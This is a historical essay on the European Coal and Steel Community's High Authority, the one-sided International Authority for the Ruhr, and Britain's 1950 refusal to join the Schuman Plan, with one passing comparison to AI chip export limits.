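# The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community: supranational control of war resources and its lessons for AI compute

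## Coal, steel and the German question after 1945

The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community was the executive body that administered common rules for the coal and steel industries of Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany from 1952 to 1967. Its nine members were not allowed to take instructions from any government, and their decisions were binding on governments and firms. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed such a body on 9 May 1950, five years after Germany's surrender.

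Schuman was trying to settle what diplomats called the German question. German factories had armed the invasions of France in 1914 and 1940, so French governments had good reason to want German industry kept small. But western Europe was short of coal for years after the war, and Germany mined more of it than all its western neighbours on the continent combined. The United States also wanted German industry producing again.

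### From coal to arms

War in this period required steel for guns, shells, tanks and warships, and for the rails and locomotives that carried everything else. Making most of that steel required coal, and only certain grades were suitable. Coking plants heat this coal without air until the gas and tar escape, leaving coke, a hard, porous fuel that is nearly pure carbon. The coke is then burned in a blast furnace with iron ore and limestone, where it supplies heat and produces a gas that removes oxygen from the ore, leaving liquid iron. This pig iron is brittle because it contains too much carbon. Steelworks burn off most of the carbon, usually adding scrap, and rolling mills shape the steel into the plate and bars that arms factories, bridge builders and carmakers all need.

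Ironmaking used large quantities of coal. The ECSC High Authority's *Report on the Situation of the Community* (1953) put the average consumption of the six countries' blast furnaces in 1951 at 971 kilograms of coke per tonne of pig iron, which it described as fairly low. In 1952, coking plants turned 81.7 million tonnes of coal into 62.9 million tonnes of coke, so a tonne of pig iron required roughly one and a quarter tonnes of coking coal. Coking coal was also scarce. The six countries had to buy nearly 11 per cent of their coal for coking from the United States, while other grades piled up unsold at French and Belgian mines.

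Coal had other military uses. It fuelled railways and power stations, and German plants had made synthetic oil from it. But an arms industry needed more than coal and iron. Donges (2024), in *Import Dependence and Strategic War Planning*, points out that German steelmakers under the Nazi regime also relied on foreign nickel and chromium for special steels, which left the industry exposed in a war.

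### The Ruhr and Lorraine

Western Europe's best coking coal lay in the Ruhr, in western Germany, and its largest iron ore deposits lay in Lorraine, in north-eastern France, part of which Germany had held from 1871 until 1918. The Institute of Economics (1925), an American research body, described the two as halves of a "highly integrated industrial system" that had supplied most of the continent's coal, iron and steel before the First World War, and that the peace had broken up. In the 1950s, according to the ECSC High Authority, an area with a radius of only 150 kilometres still accounted for more than 90 per cent of the six countries' coal production, over 75 per cent of their iron ore and over 74 per cent of their steel, and national frontiers ran all through it.

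After the Second World War, France depended on the Ruhr for coke more than the Ruhr depended on France for ore, which helps to explain why the proposal to share came from Paris. French steelworks had plenty of ore but too little coke, and in 1952 Germany supplied 6.6 million of the 8 million tonnes of coke that the six member countries sold to one another. German steelmakers lost the Lorraine mines in 1918 and, as Donges recounts, turned to imports. After the second war they were still buying large quantities of rich ore from Sweden and other countries outside the Community.

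The output figures below come from CVCE's *The production of coal and steel in Europe (1936-1958)* (2000), a set of official statistics in a Luxembourg archive on European integration. The Saar, a coal and steel district on the French border, has its own line because it was then politically autonomous and economically tied to France.

| | Coal, 1950 (million tonnes) | Steel, 1951 (million tonnes) |
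|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 110.8 | 13.5 |
| France | 50.8 | 9.8 |
| Belgium | 27.3 | 5.1 |
| Saar | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| Netherlands | 12.2 | 0.6 |
| Italy | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Luxembourg | none | 3.1 |
| All six countries, with the Saar | 217.3 | 37.7 |

In 1938 Germany made 17.9 million tonnes of steel, nearly three times France's 6.2 million. In 1951 the combined output of France and the Saar came within about a million tonnes of West Germany's. Wartime destruction and Allied restrictions had produced this near-parity, and French officials did not expect it to outlast the restrictions.

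### France's problem in early 1950

The three western occupying powers, the United States, Britain and France, had capped German steel output and were dismantling some plants as reparations. An International Authority for the Ruhr also had a say in where the district's coal and steel went. By late 1949 these controls were loosening. Secretary of State Dean Acheson set out the American aim in a telegram to President Truman, *The Secretary of State to the President* (Office of the Historian, 1949), saying that a new Allied agreement on dismantling should advance Germany's integration into Western Europe. He added that Schuman had gone to great lengths with his own government to meet American and British wishes.

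German History in Documents and Images' *The Petersberg Agreement (November 22, 1949)* (1949) sets out the bargain that followed. The Allies took seven steel plants off the dismantling list, including the big Thyssen works at Duisburg, along with synthetic oil and rubber plants. West Germany agreed to apply to join the Ruhr Authority and to stay disarmed. The ceiling on steel remained at 11.1 million tonnes a year, but the country now had more furnaces with which to reach it.

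Jean Monnet, who ran France's national economic plan, thought the ceiling on German steel output would not hold. *Discussion paper by Jean Monnet (3 May 1950)* (Monnet, 1950) set out the likely sequence for the French government. Germany was already asking to raise the ceiling from 11 to 14 million tonnes. France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and France would state some reservations and give in. German steel was cheaper than French steel, so French manufacturers would call for protection, the pre-war cartels would return, and Germany might look to the East for markets and later for political agreements. Monnet expected the decisions to begin at a conference in London within days. He believed the United States would accept a different solution if France offered a constructive one first.

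He was close to right about the number. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1952), the record of Britain's Parliament, put West German steel output in 1951 at 13.5 million tonnes, well over the legal limit. The occupying powers had consented to the excess on condition that it served Western defence. Similarly, an Allied agreement in the treaty collection of Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1951), kept the ceiling of 11.1 million tonnes but let the Allied High Commission waive it for the defence effort. Germany exceeded the limit more because of rearmament than for the sake of its own recovery, but the result for a French steelmaker was much the same.

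Historians have asked how far the Community was about peace and how far about business. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009), a study of French diplomacy, treats it as the product of ordinary political bargaining, with France determined to limit the competitive advantages of German heavy industry. The pages on steel prices and dumping in Monnet's paper give that reading a good deal of support. But the paper opens with the fear of another war, and Monnet seems not to have regarded war and industrial competition as separate problems. West Germany had its own reason to consider the French plan. According to Europeana's *Franco-German problems*, relations had reached an impasse over the Saar, and the plan put Germany on an equal footing with France, which no Allied control had done.

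### What Schuman proposed

Schuman announced the plan in Paris on 9 May 1950. Acheson (1950), in *The Secretary of State to the Acting Secretary of State*, cabled Washington the next day that the initiative was entirely French, and that Schuman had mentioned it to him beforehand only casually and in general terms. The official text, in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, contains these proposals:

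- France and West Germany would place all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation open to other European countries.
- Governments would appoint independent people to the High Authority, with equal representation, and would agree on a chairman. Its decisions would bind the member countries, subject to some means of appeal.
- The High Authority would modernise production, supply coal and steel to all members' markets on identical terms, develop exports jointly, and improve and even out the living conditions of workers.
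- Members would at once stop charging customs duties on coal and steel moving between them, and freight rates would no longer discriminate between countries.
- During a transition there would be a production and investment plan, a mechanism for evening out prices, and a fund to help firms restructure.
- The ownership of firms would stay as it was. The High Authority would respect the powers of the Ruhr Authority, and Germany's other obligations, for as long as those remained in force.
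- A representative of the United Nations would report publicly on the scheme twice a year.
- The governments would write all this into a treaty for their parliaments to ratify, with an arbitrator to break any deadlock in the negotiations.

Schuman presented the plan as a first step towards a European federation. He also claimed that shared production would make a war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The later peace does not by itself confirm this forecast. He did not explain how shared production would prevent war, and the negotiated treaty was mostly about markets.

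Some details changed before the treaty was signed. The signed text, in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), dropped the United Nations observer and required only that the High Authority keep the United Nations informed. It also replaced equal representation with a limit of two members per country on the nine-member High Authority.

### What pooling meant

Pooling means placing an industry of several states under common rules and a common authority without changing who owns it. Members did not draw coal from a shared stock. The six governments agreed in Article 83 that the Community would leave the ownership of firms alone, so France's nationalised coal company stayed in state hands and private steel firms stayed private. The High Authority left production to the enterprises and described its own task as forming a common market and making sure that everyone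 kept to common rules.

The Community went further than an ordinary customs union in removing barriers between its six members. In a customs union, members drop the duties between them and charge outsiders a single tariff. Besides duties and quotas, Article 4 outlawed subsidies, discrimination between buyers, and agreements by which producers divided up markets. The High Authority reasoned that ending customs duties would achieve little if firms or governments could rebuild the same barriers by other means. German mines, for example, were charging foreign buyers on average 5 marks a tonne more than domestic ones, and removing a tariff would not have changed that.

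The six member states coordinated their external trade policy less than a customs union does. Each government kept its own tariff on coal and steel from non-member countries, within upper and lower limits that the ministers could set only by unanimous vote, and still issued its own import and export licences.

### The institutions and their acts

The treaty created four institutions. The High Authority, which sat in Luxembourg, was the executive. The Special Council of Ministers (the Council) had one minister from each government and linked the High Authority's work to national economic policy. Some of the High Authority's measures needed the Council's assent ("concurrence" in the 1951 English text) to take effect. The Common Assembly, which supervised the High Authority, had 78 delegates, in practice members of the national parliaments. A Court of Justice of seven judges settled disputes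 about the treaty. A Consultative Committee of producers, workers, and consumers and dealers advised the High Authority but was not one of the four institutions.

Under Article 14 of the treaty, the High Authority could issue three kinds of act. A decision was binding in every detail. A recommendation was binding as to its aim, but the government or firm that received it could choose the means. Despite its name, it was closer to a present-day European Union directive than to advice. An opinion had no binding force. The High Authority could issue a recommendation wherever it had the power to issue a decision.

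### Timeline

- **18 April 1951.** Ministers of the six states sign the treaty in Paris.
- **23 July 1952.** The treaty enters into force, for a term of fifty years.
- **10 August 1952.** The High Authority holds its first session in Luxembourg, with Monnet as president. The Council and the Assembly first meet in September, and the judges take their oath in December.
- **10 February 1953.** The common market opens for coal, iron ore and scrap. Steel follows on 1 May.
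- **1 July 1967.** The High Authority merges with the executives of two younger bodies, the European Economic Community and Euratom, into a single Commission, which takes over its powers under the treaty.
- **23 July 2002.** The treaty expires. CVCE's *The beginnings of the ECSC* includes film of the ceremony in Brussels at which officials lowered the Community's flag.

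## One-sided control: the International Authority for the Ruhr

One-sided control is control that some states impose on another without accepting it themselves. Under mutual control, each party submits its own industry to the rules it applies to the others. The distinction depends on whom the rules bind, not on who votes. A country can have a seat and votes on a body that regulates only that country. West Germany was in this position in the International Authority for the Ruhr, which the United States, Britain, France and the Benelux states (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) created in 1949. *Watch on the Rhine*, a comment on Schuman's offer published in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson in May 1950, counted the Authority among France's "one-sided plans". Current American limits on selling AI chips to China are one-sided in the same sense.

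According to CVCE's *The Ruhr question*, the French foreign ministry first asked for international ownership of Germany's mines and steelworks. The other occupying powers refused, and in November 1947 the British and Americans put a German administration in charge of the Ruhr mines. In March 1948 the United States accepted a regulatory authority instead, on condition that the authority served the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery. Britain agreed largely because it wanted French consent to a West German government.

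### The terms of the Ruhr agreement

The six governments signed the agreement in London on 28 April 1949. Its preamble gives the Authority's purposes as keeping the Ruhr's resources from being used for aggression again and assuring other countries fair access to its coal, coke and steel (Department of State, *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr (London, 28 April 1949)*, 1949). The members were the six signatories and Germany. On the governing Council, the United States, Britain, France and Germany had three votes each, and the Benelux states had one each. Most decisions needed only eight of the fifteen votes, and the three occupying powers together had nine.

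These weights come from a six-power paper of 1948 in the records of the Department of State, written when there was no West German government to vote. Until such a government accepted the agreement's obligations, a joint representative of the occupation authorities cast Germany's three votes as a block. In practice, the representative was a British officer.

Germany had no vote on whether it was in default or on what measures should follow. A 1948 draft, also in the files of the Department of State, explicitly barred it from voting on its own default. The signed text excluded it by reserving such decisions for the "Signatory Governments", since Germany was a member of the Authority but not a signatory. A majority of the signatories' twelve votes could declare Germany in default and recommend measures against it.

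Article 14 gave the Authority its central power, which was to divide the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German consumption and export. The Authority did this by setting minimum amounts that the Ruhr had to make available for export, and it had to take Germany's essential needs into account. It did not decide how much each foreign country received, so France could use the Authority to get coal out of Germany but not to reserve that coal for Lorraine.

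Article 15 let the Authority order changes to German freight rates, prices, tariffs and other practices that unfairly obstructed foreign buyers. Its investigators could question officials and firms and examine records and installations. The Authority relied on the occupation authorities for enforcement, and the German government was to take over that duty when the occupation ended. The Authority might then also inherit some of the occupiers' powers over disarmament, ownership and investment in the Ruhr, unless the signatories gave them to another international body.

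### Other limits on German industry

The Authority was one of several one-sided controls, and the Allies had considered much harsher ones. The Morgenthau Plan, an American wartime scheme, would have stripped the Ruhr of its factories and closed its mines. Ophüls (1951), an official in the German justice ministry, recalled in *Von der Ruhrbehörde zum Schumanplan*, a history of the Authority, that the Allies never seriously tried to carry out the plan there. They did dismantle factories and cap German steel output, though they nearly doubled the cap at the end of 1947.

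The Military Security Board, an Allied body that supervised German disarmament, had to approve the rebuilding of any dismantled works. German yards could build tankers only up to 7,200 tons. A separate Allied law broke up the big coal and steel groups.

The steel ceiling was the limit that most directly affected Germany's capacity to arm, and it weakened quickly. The Allies tried to enforce it by licensing alterations to steelworks, allowing modernisation that did not substantially add to capacity. The exemption for defence steel, which began in late 1950, made this licensing less effective. In February 1951 Britain's military chiefs accepted the security risk of lifting the limits on capacity, partly because they wanted more steel for rearmament. British officials that spring considered the ceiling largely unworkable, but France still insisted on keeping it.

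### Petersberg and the quarrel in the Bundestag

The new West German government had to decide whether to take up its seat. According to the cabinet minutes of 25 October 1949 (Bundesregierung, 1949), Chancellor Konrad Adenauer favoured joining. He argued that foreign governments would see a refusal as obstruction and that American loans for the Ruhr would come only if Germany joined. The economics minister hoped that the Authority would reduce British influence over the mines and steelworks. The interior minister worried about the coming state election in North Rhine-Westphalia, which includes the Ruhr. The labour minister suggested making a trade unionist the deputy delegate to soften opposition at home.

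Dismantling settled the question of German membership. On 15 November 1949, Adenauer told parliament he had heard from the Allied side that the Western powers treated dismantling as a question of security (Deutscher Bundestag, *17. Sitzung*, 1949). They would regard it as a contribution to security if Germany recognised the Ruhr agreement and sent a voting member instead of an observer. A week later he signed the Petersberg Agreement, accepting membership in exchange for an end to much of the dismantling. In the English text published by the Dutch foreign ministry (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 1951), the membership clause attached no special conditions to German accession.

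The debate began on 24 November and ran through the night. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *18. Sitzung* (1949), Adenauer argued that Germany was giving nothing away, because the Authority's powers already bound the Ruhr. He said Germany could escape them only by force, which it did not have, so it might as well cast its own three votes. A Communist member jeered at the power of three votes against fifteen.

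Erich Ollenhauer, speaking for the opposition Social Democrats, objected that Article 15 had not been changed and would let foreigners shape prices and wages throughout Germany and regulate Ruhr output to suit their own business cycles. He also read out the clause that kept the rescued steelworks under the 11.1 million tonne ceiling, and complained that government speakers had avoided it.

Adenauer answered that the only choice was between sending a representative and letting dismantling continue to completion. Kurt Schumacher, the Social Democratic leader, called him "the Chancellor of the Allies". The parliament's president suspended the sitting at 3.21 a.m. and excluded Schumacher for twenty sitting days when he refused to withdraw the remark. *Adenauer Negotiates Greater Sovereignty for West Germany* (Downs, 1949), a radio report for the American network CBS, described the debate as the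 stormiest in the parliament's three-month history. The parliament then approved the agreement.

### The Authority at work

The Authority started work in Düsseldorf in September 1949. Its main activity was setting coal exports every quarter. It never allocated steel, because foreign buyers had no trouble getting it. The Council made its first four coal allocations unanimously, with German agreement, and by the spring of 1950 coal was in surplus.

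The labour minister had his way about the deputy delegate. Heinz Potthoff, whom the unions nominated, described the first year from inside the Council. Potthoff (1950), in *Ruhrbehörde im Zwielicht*, reported three disputes:

- **Coal prices.** Foreign buyers paid on average 5.46 marks a tonne more than German ones for Ruhr coal and coke. Most of the Council wanted to close the gap by January 1951, at a cost to West Germany of about 100 million marks a year. The German delegation, with mainly British support, held the cut to 1.09 marks.
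- **Rail freight.** France complained that German railways charged 4.66 pfennigs per tonne-kilometre on coal for French and Luxembourg steelworks, but 2.3 on coal for German seaports. The Germans replied that other countries used freight rates in the same way, and asked them to publish theirs.
- **Information.** Some members demanded detailed German production plans for 1950 to 1952, though other countries no longer had to file theirs with the Marshall Plan organisation. The Germans refused, and the Council settled for much less detailed figures.

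Potthoff thought that the majority had preferred compromise to using its full legal powers. Compromise was easier while coal was plentiful, but demand surged after the Korean War began in June 1950. *Agreement To Spread Europe's Coal And Coke* (1950) reported that by December, eighteen countries meeting in Geneva had estimated that they would need to import 19.5 million tonnes of coal and coke over the next three months. For each of the first three quarters of 1951, the Authority's other members outvoted Germany on how much it had to export.

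By the autumn, governments feared that these disputes would damage the Schuman treaty's chances of ratification. They moved the bargaining to the Allied High Commission in Bonn, where officials used a formula to tie exports to production and let Germany raise its export price. In practice, this ended the Ruhr Authority's coal allocations before the High Authority existed.

French officials were dissatisfied for almost the opposite reason to the Germans. The Authority had little money, its work overlapped with that of the High Commission, and the British and Americans dominated it. France and the Benelux states together had six votes, two short of a majority, so if Germany objected, France needed British or American help to tighten control. CVCE notes that the British preferred to take important questions to the Marshall Plan organisation, where they had a veto. Potthoff mentioned that the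 Western Allies had harshly criticised the Authority's "inadequate activity" as a security body.

### Did France give up a real hold?

Monnet's forecast that the steel ceiling would give way was also an argument against controlling Germany alone. Such a control gave every German government a reason to seek its removal, and it depended on allies who had less and less interest in enforcing it. Monnet believed that the peace of 1919 had failed because the victors built discrimination into it, and that the Allies were repeating the mistake. Rules that also bound France would be easier for Germans to accept, and he hoped they would therefore last.

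There is a serious case for one-sided control. France had a vote on how much coal Germany must export, access to figures and installations, a legal ceiling on German steel, and the prospect of further powers after the occupation. The Community would lift the ceiling and leave German firms freer to expand. Ophüls told German readers that the Schuman Plan would strengthen the Ruhr and that the pit closures would fall in Belgium and France. In November 1949 the hold over Germany was strong enough to bring it into the Authority, which most Germans opposed.

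But this control depended on the occupation, which the occupying powers were ending. By May 1951 British officials doubted that the Germans would carry out the Authority's decisions for much longer. France could probably have kept the Authority for another year or two, but it would have gained less and less from it. Instead Schuman offered to end it in exchange for a treaty that Germany would sign. According to a memorandum in Foreign Office (1951), French negotiators still wanted the Military Security Board to control what Germans used finished steel for, and wanted the break-up of the big groups to continue. On this evidence Monnet was right that the controls would not last, but it doesn't follow that whatever replaced them would keep France as safe.

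### Would equal votes have been enough?

Germany had as many votes as France, Britain or the United States on ordinary decisions, but no vote on default or on amending the agreement. The Authority therefore comes close to a trial of equal votes without equal obligations, and most Germans rejected it. Giving Germany the missing votes would not have met the main objection, which was that the Council regulated German coal but no other country's.

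Ophüls stated the objection precisely. He accepted that a country with plenty of coal should share it in a shortage, provided that its neighbours bought its coal in normal times and cut their own output along with it in a slump. The Ruhr agreement included only the obligation to share, so the Ruhr served as a buffer for other countries' industries. The table sets out his comparison.

| | Ruhr agreement, 1949 | Coal and Steel Community treaty, 1951 |
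|---|---|---|
| Shortage | The Authority can require exports from the Ruhr | The Community can share out the production of all members |
| Normal trade | Germany must not obstruct foreign buyers; they need not admit German coal | All members must open their markets to one another |
| Slump | No other country has to cut its own output | Limits on production apply to all members |

Giving Germany more votes would not have made the control less one-sided. With a few more, Germany could still have been outvoted by countries that bore none of the burden. With enough to block decisions, it could have stopped any export requirement, which would have made the control voluntary. Germany's seat had some value, as the compromise on coal prices showed, but it protected Germany least during the 1951 shortage, when the stakes were highest.

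German demands at the time support the same conclusion. Karl Arnold, premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, proposed a common scheme for Germany, France and the Benelux states on 1 January 1949. The trade unions wanted the Authority to cover all of Europe's heavy industry, and Adenauer wanted it extended to the French, Belgian and Luxembourg coal and steel districts. They all wanted other countries to come under the same rules. Ophüls was writing in a government bulletin while the treaty awaited ratification, so he had reason to present it favourably, but Arnold made his proposal more than a year before Schuman made his.

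Even under common rules, a shared allocation would have drawn most heavily on the Ruhr, because it was the largest coalfield. Ophüls was willing to accept that in return for open markets.

### The end of the Authority

Schuman had promised in his declaration to respect the Authority's powers, but during the treaty negotiations it became clear that two sets of rules could not govern the same coal. On 18 April 1951, the day the six states signed the treaty, he published a letter promising that France would work to abolish both the Authority and the steel ceiling. The Foreign Office memorandum of 28 May recommended that Britain agree. A news agency dispatch in the Fondation Jean Monnet's archive file *Autorité internationale de la Ruhr* reports that the British made their consent conditional on deliveries of German scrap metal.

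The six signatories agreed on 19 October 1951 to wind down the Authority's main functions once the treaty was ratified, and to close it when the common market opened. The German government's press office welcomed the decision in *Freedom for the Ruhr* (1952), published in its Bulletin. CVCE dates the official end of the Authority's regulatory work to 27 May 1952. The Ruhr agreement itself ended on 10 February 1953, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, *Agreement for the establishment of an International Authority for the Ruhr*. The common market opened for coal the same day.

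## Supranational authority, and why Britain refused it

A supranational authority can bind states and firms with decisions that no single government controls. The High Authority met this definition, but the Ruhr Authority did not. A majority on the Ruhr Authority's Council could overrule Germany, but everyone who voted there did so on behalf of a government. According to *Supranational Ideals and Pragmatic Choices* (Seidel, 2009), the word "supranational" entered the debate on European integration with the Schuman Plan, and Article 9 of the treaty applied it to the duties of the High Authority's members.

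### Three tests

Three features together distinguish a supranational authority from ordinary cooperation between governments:

1. Its members take no instructions. Article 9 imposed this rule on the High Authority's nine members, and the governments promised not to try to influence them.
2. A majority binds the minority. Five of the nine could take a decision, so both German members could vote against a measure and the Ruhr would still have to comply.
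3. Its decisions reach firms directly. A steelworks had to obey a decision addressed to it without any national parliament passing a law, and the High Authority could fine it for disobeying.

The table applies these tests to four kinds of body. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) was the Marshall Plan organisation.

| | Members free of government instructions | Majority binds minority | Decisions bind firms directly |
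|---|---|---|---|
| OEEC | No | No, each government had a veto | No |
| Ruhr Authority | No | Yes | No, it relied on the occupation authorities |
| High Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal government | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A federation also passes all three tests, but its powers are broader. A federal government usually controls defence, foreign policy and taxes, and answers to its own voters. The High Authority had power over only two industries, and the member states kept their armies, police and general taxes. Philip (1951), in *European Coal and Steel Community*, a report for the Council of Europe's assembly, called the High Authority in effect "a kind of European Federal Ministry for coal and steel". That description is fair, although there was no federal government for the ministry to belong to.

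### May and June 1950

The French ambassador told Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, about the plan on the afternoon of 9 May, and Schuman announced it the same day. Clement Attlee, the Prime Minister, gave Parliament this account and said the enthusiastic German response had justified the method (Hansard, *Schuman Plan (Anglo-French discussions)*, 1950). Acheson, the US Secretary of State, had been in Paris the day before the announcement. On 11 May Bevin complained privately that the announcement had embarrassed him, because MPs naturally assumed he had known all about it (*Record of conversations between Mr. Bevin, Mr. Acheson and Mr. Schuman*, 1950). In public that day, Attlee called the plan a "notable contribution" to solving a major European problem and promised to study its economic implications carefully (Hansard, 1950).

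Monnet then explained the procedure to British officials. Governments would first accept two principles: the pooling of coal and steel, and a high authority whose decisions bound them. They would then put those principles into a treaty and settle the practical details afterwards. The French were definite about this order, though they had not worked out how the scheme would operate. West Germany agreed. On 25 May, Bevin suggested that France and Germany begin direct talks, which Britain might join, according to CVCE's *The British position on the Schuman proposal*.

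In a memorandum of 30 May, France denied that it was demanding a prior undertaking and said that only a signed and ratified treaty would commit anyone. This seemed to make a compromise possible. Britain offered to take part if the joint announcement included a paragraph saying that Britain hoped to be able to join the eventual scheme but could promise nothing more precise. France refused. Under its own text of 1 June, the governments would declare pooling and a binding high authority to be their "immediate aim", and France wanted a reply by 8 p.m. the next day.

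The Cabinet met on 2 June with Herbert Morrison, Attlee's deputy, in the chair. Attlee, Bevin and the Chancellor, Stafford Cripps, were absent, though Morrison had spoken to Bevin that morning. The British Cabinet's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet on the refusal to participate* (1950) show general agreement that Britain could not accept the principle before it knew any details. Ministers resented the deadline, which one point in the minutes calls an ultimatum. They proposed a meeting of ministers instead, but France replied that this would only cause delay. On 3 June Britain announced that it would neither accept nor reject the principles in advance. The six other governments opened their talks in Paris on 20 June.

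The Dutch had accepted the French text while reserving the right to go back on its principles if these proved unworkable. Conservatives and Liberals asked the Commons to vote for joining the talks on the same terms, and the two-day debate is the fullest public statement of the cases for and against. In the first day's record, Hansard's *Schuman Plan*, Cripps argued that the Dutch reservation covered only whether the principles could be put into practice, not whether there should be a high authority at all. He also doubted that France would have accepted such a reservation from Britain. He told MPs that the Netherlands had a fortieth of the coal production and a hundred-and-fiftieth of the steel, while Britain had half the coal and a third of the steel.

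Winston Churchill, leading the opposition, answered on 27 June that the memorandum of 30 May had removed the risk, because Parliament could still reject any treaty (Hansard's *Schuman Plan*). The government won both votes, by 20 and 13.

Lord Brand, who broadly supported the government, attributed the French condition to national habit. He told the House of Lords that the French reasoned from principles to details and the British did the reverse (Hansard (1950)). Cripps and Churchill gave more political explanations. Cripps thought that a British attempt to debate the principle might have destroyed the new agreement between France and Germany. Churchill thought that the French expected a Labour government to attend only to wreck the plan. If either was right, the condition was meant to keep out the kind of participant Britain proposed to be.

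### The British reasons

Ministers talked in public mostly about industry and jobs. But on the morning of the Cabinet meeting, their officials had advised them that the economic arguments for joining or staying out were inconclusive and that "the main issues are really political" (Committee of Officials, 1950, in *Documents on British Policy Overseas*). Schuman had described his plan as a step towards federation, and Britain's settled policy was to make no irrevocable commitment to Europe unless it could measure the consequences. Britain had also just agreed to develop the Atlantic alliance further. The officials also thought that refusing was unlikely to keep Britain out of later European discussions.

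The industrial objections were nonetheless sincere, and Labour MPs felt them strongly. The state had taken over the coal mines in 1947, and Parliament had passed a law to nationalise steel. On 13 June an MP asked Attlee who would employ Britain's three-quarters of a million miners under the plan, and Attlee said he could not answer without details. But Churchill pointed out that Schuman's declaration had promised to leave ownership alone.

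Control was the more serious worry. The government was closing uneconomic pits and opening new ones, and Cripps asked whether these decisions would now be left to a body that could put a whole coalfield out of work "without any social or political responsibility". He compared this with shipbuilding between the wars, when a company set up by the industry had bought up yards and shut them.

John Strachey, the Secretary of State for War, took this objection furthest. The notes for his speech at Colchester on 1 July warned of "dictators" who could close half the mines of South Wales or the steel mills of Sheffield. Ten days later he told the Commons that he regretted his tone but stood by the objection (Hansard (1950)). He said he would accept considerable limits on national sovereignty, so long as the people who ran the coal and steel industries were responsible to governments.

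Labour's commitment to national planning was behind this. The government meant to maintain full employment by directing investment and output in the basic industries, which it could hardly do if another body controlled coal and steel. The Cabinet said it could not risk "our key industries, our export trade and our level of employment" sight unseen. In its memorandum of 30 May, France had tried to address this concern by stating that the High Authority's task would exclude anything that compromised full employment in countries that had already achieved it. But when France made this promise, nobody had yet drafted the Authority's powers.

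British exports also faced lower tariffs in the Commonwealth, in return for similar treatment in Britain. Cripps wanted to know what would happen to these preferences, and how Britain would pay for its imports if the authority reduced Britain's share of overseas coal and steel markets. The Cabinet added that it should be slow to accept the principle without consulting Commonwealth governments. But Attlee told MPs on 13 June that he did not think there had been time for any consultation before Britain replied. Two weeks later he said only that the Commonwealth had been "kept fully informed". Commonwealth governments had little to do with the decision of 2 June, even though Commonwealth trade mattered to Britain.

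The last objection was to rule by officials whom no voter could remove. Maurice Edelman, a Labour MP who welcomed the plan's purpose, called the High Authority's independent members "an oligarchy imposed on Europe". He doubted they would be independent, since they were bound to have national and perhaps commercial ties. He preferred a board of employers, trade unions, consumers and governments. On 5 July, Attlee said the government could not agree in advance to hand the country's most vital economic forces to an authority "not responsible to Governments" (Hansard (1950)).

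Cripps defended the alternative by pointing to its results. Britain's trade with the OEEC countries had grown from £600 million in 1947 to an annual rate of £1,140 million in early 1950. The same governments were about to set up a European payments union, which had been difficult for Britain to negotiate because other countries also used sterling. Cripps believed they had reached agreement because each had to compromise or see the talks fail. If a supranational body had imposed a scheme by majority vote, Britain would have left. He concluded that such an authority could hardly work among democracies unless they had first formed a full federation, and Britain would not join a federation limited to western Europe.

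Anthony Eden, the Conservative spokesman on foreign affairs, replied that Labour had already accepted the idea of a more powerful body. The government had supported a United Nations plan for an atomic energy authority that would own nuclear fuel, license research and inspect for secret work. Cripps answered that governments would have instructed their representatives on that body. Both men had a point by the tests above, since the plan's powers went beyond the High Authority's, but Cripps was asking who would direct the people using them. Eden also quoted a resolution of the 1948 Labour conference in favour of "supra-national agencies" to allocate coal and steel among socialist states. The resolution wasn't government policy, but it suggests that some in the party objected less to supranational control than to the likely politics of the people in charge.

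### The Conservative scheme and the association of 1954

The Conservatives did not offer to join the High Authority as Schuman had described it. Eden would accept binding decisions if he was satisfied with the conditions and safeguards. Churchill said he would refuse an authority that could tell Britain to stop mining coal and grow tomatoes, then asked, "But why not be there to give the answer?" He also ruled out Britain becoming an ordinary member of a European federation.

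In August 1950 two Conservatives, Harold Macmillan and David Eccles, proposed a possible version of their party's safeguards at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, an intergovernmental body with a consultative assembly. Their coal and steel authority would answer to a committee of ministers in which governments kept a veto. Macmillan told the assembly that Europe had not overthrown the divine right of kings to submit to "the divine right of experts". The scheme fails the second test completely and the first mostly, because members whom ministers can overrule don't have the final decision. Monnet rejected it, telling Macmillan that giving up sovereignty in a limited but decisive field was the indispensable first principle of the French plan.

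The economic historian Alan Milward finds that by the middle of July 1950 British ministers and officials had already agreed on a looser association with whatever body the Six created. He sums up this policy as "With, but not of", a phrase Churchill later used about the planned European army. Britain sent a delegation to the High Authority in Luxembourg, and France pressed Britain for closer ties, according to *Foreign Office Files for Post-War Europe*, a guide to the archives from Adam Matthew Publications.

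The association agreement, signed in London on 21 December 1954, set up a Council of Association in which British and High Authority representatives exchanged information and consulted each other on coal and steel. The Council could not overrule either side or give orders to British firms. Britain could regularly put its views to the High Authority and kept full control of its own industries, but it had no vote on the Community's rules. The Community's treaty also gave outsiders little protection. In May 1951, French officials had confirmed to British and American officials that non-members had no safeguard if the Community cut its coal exports.

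### Objections inside the Six

Charles de Gaulle, then in opposition, mocked the plan as a jumble of coal and steel. His movement shared the British objection to appointed experts without a popular mandate, and wanted a confederation of governments that the peoples of Europe would approve by referendum. It also feared that Germany would dominate a Community without Britain. Churchill had warned the Commons in June 1950 that Germany would be the strongest member of any pool Britain stayed out of. The French National Assembly approved the treaty in December 1951 by 377 votes to 233, with Gaullists and Communists voting against it.

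The German Social Democrats had different complaints. Schumacher, who had fiercely attacked the Ruhr Authority, called the Europe of the Six conservative, clerical, capitalist and dominated by cartels. He objected that it left out Britain and Scandinavia, where his party had friends in government, and that it would make German reunification harder. The Social Democrats also thought Germany was still not treated as an equal. The Allies were breaking up the Ruhr's coal and steel groups while French firms faced nothing similar, and the Saar remained tied to France. West Germany's trade unions nonetheless supported the plan, and the Bundestag approved the treaty in January 1952 by 232 votes to 143.

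De Gaulle's followers were closer to the British position than Schumacher was, because they opposed supranational authority itself. Schumacher might have accepted it in a larger Europe with more socialists, on terms that treated Germany equally.

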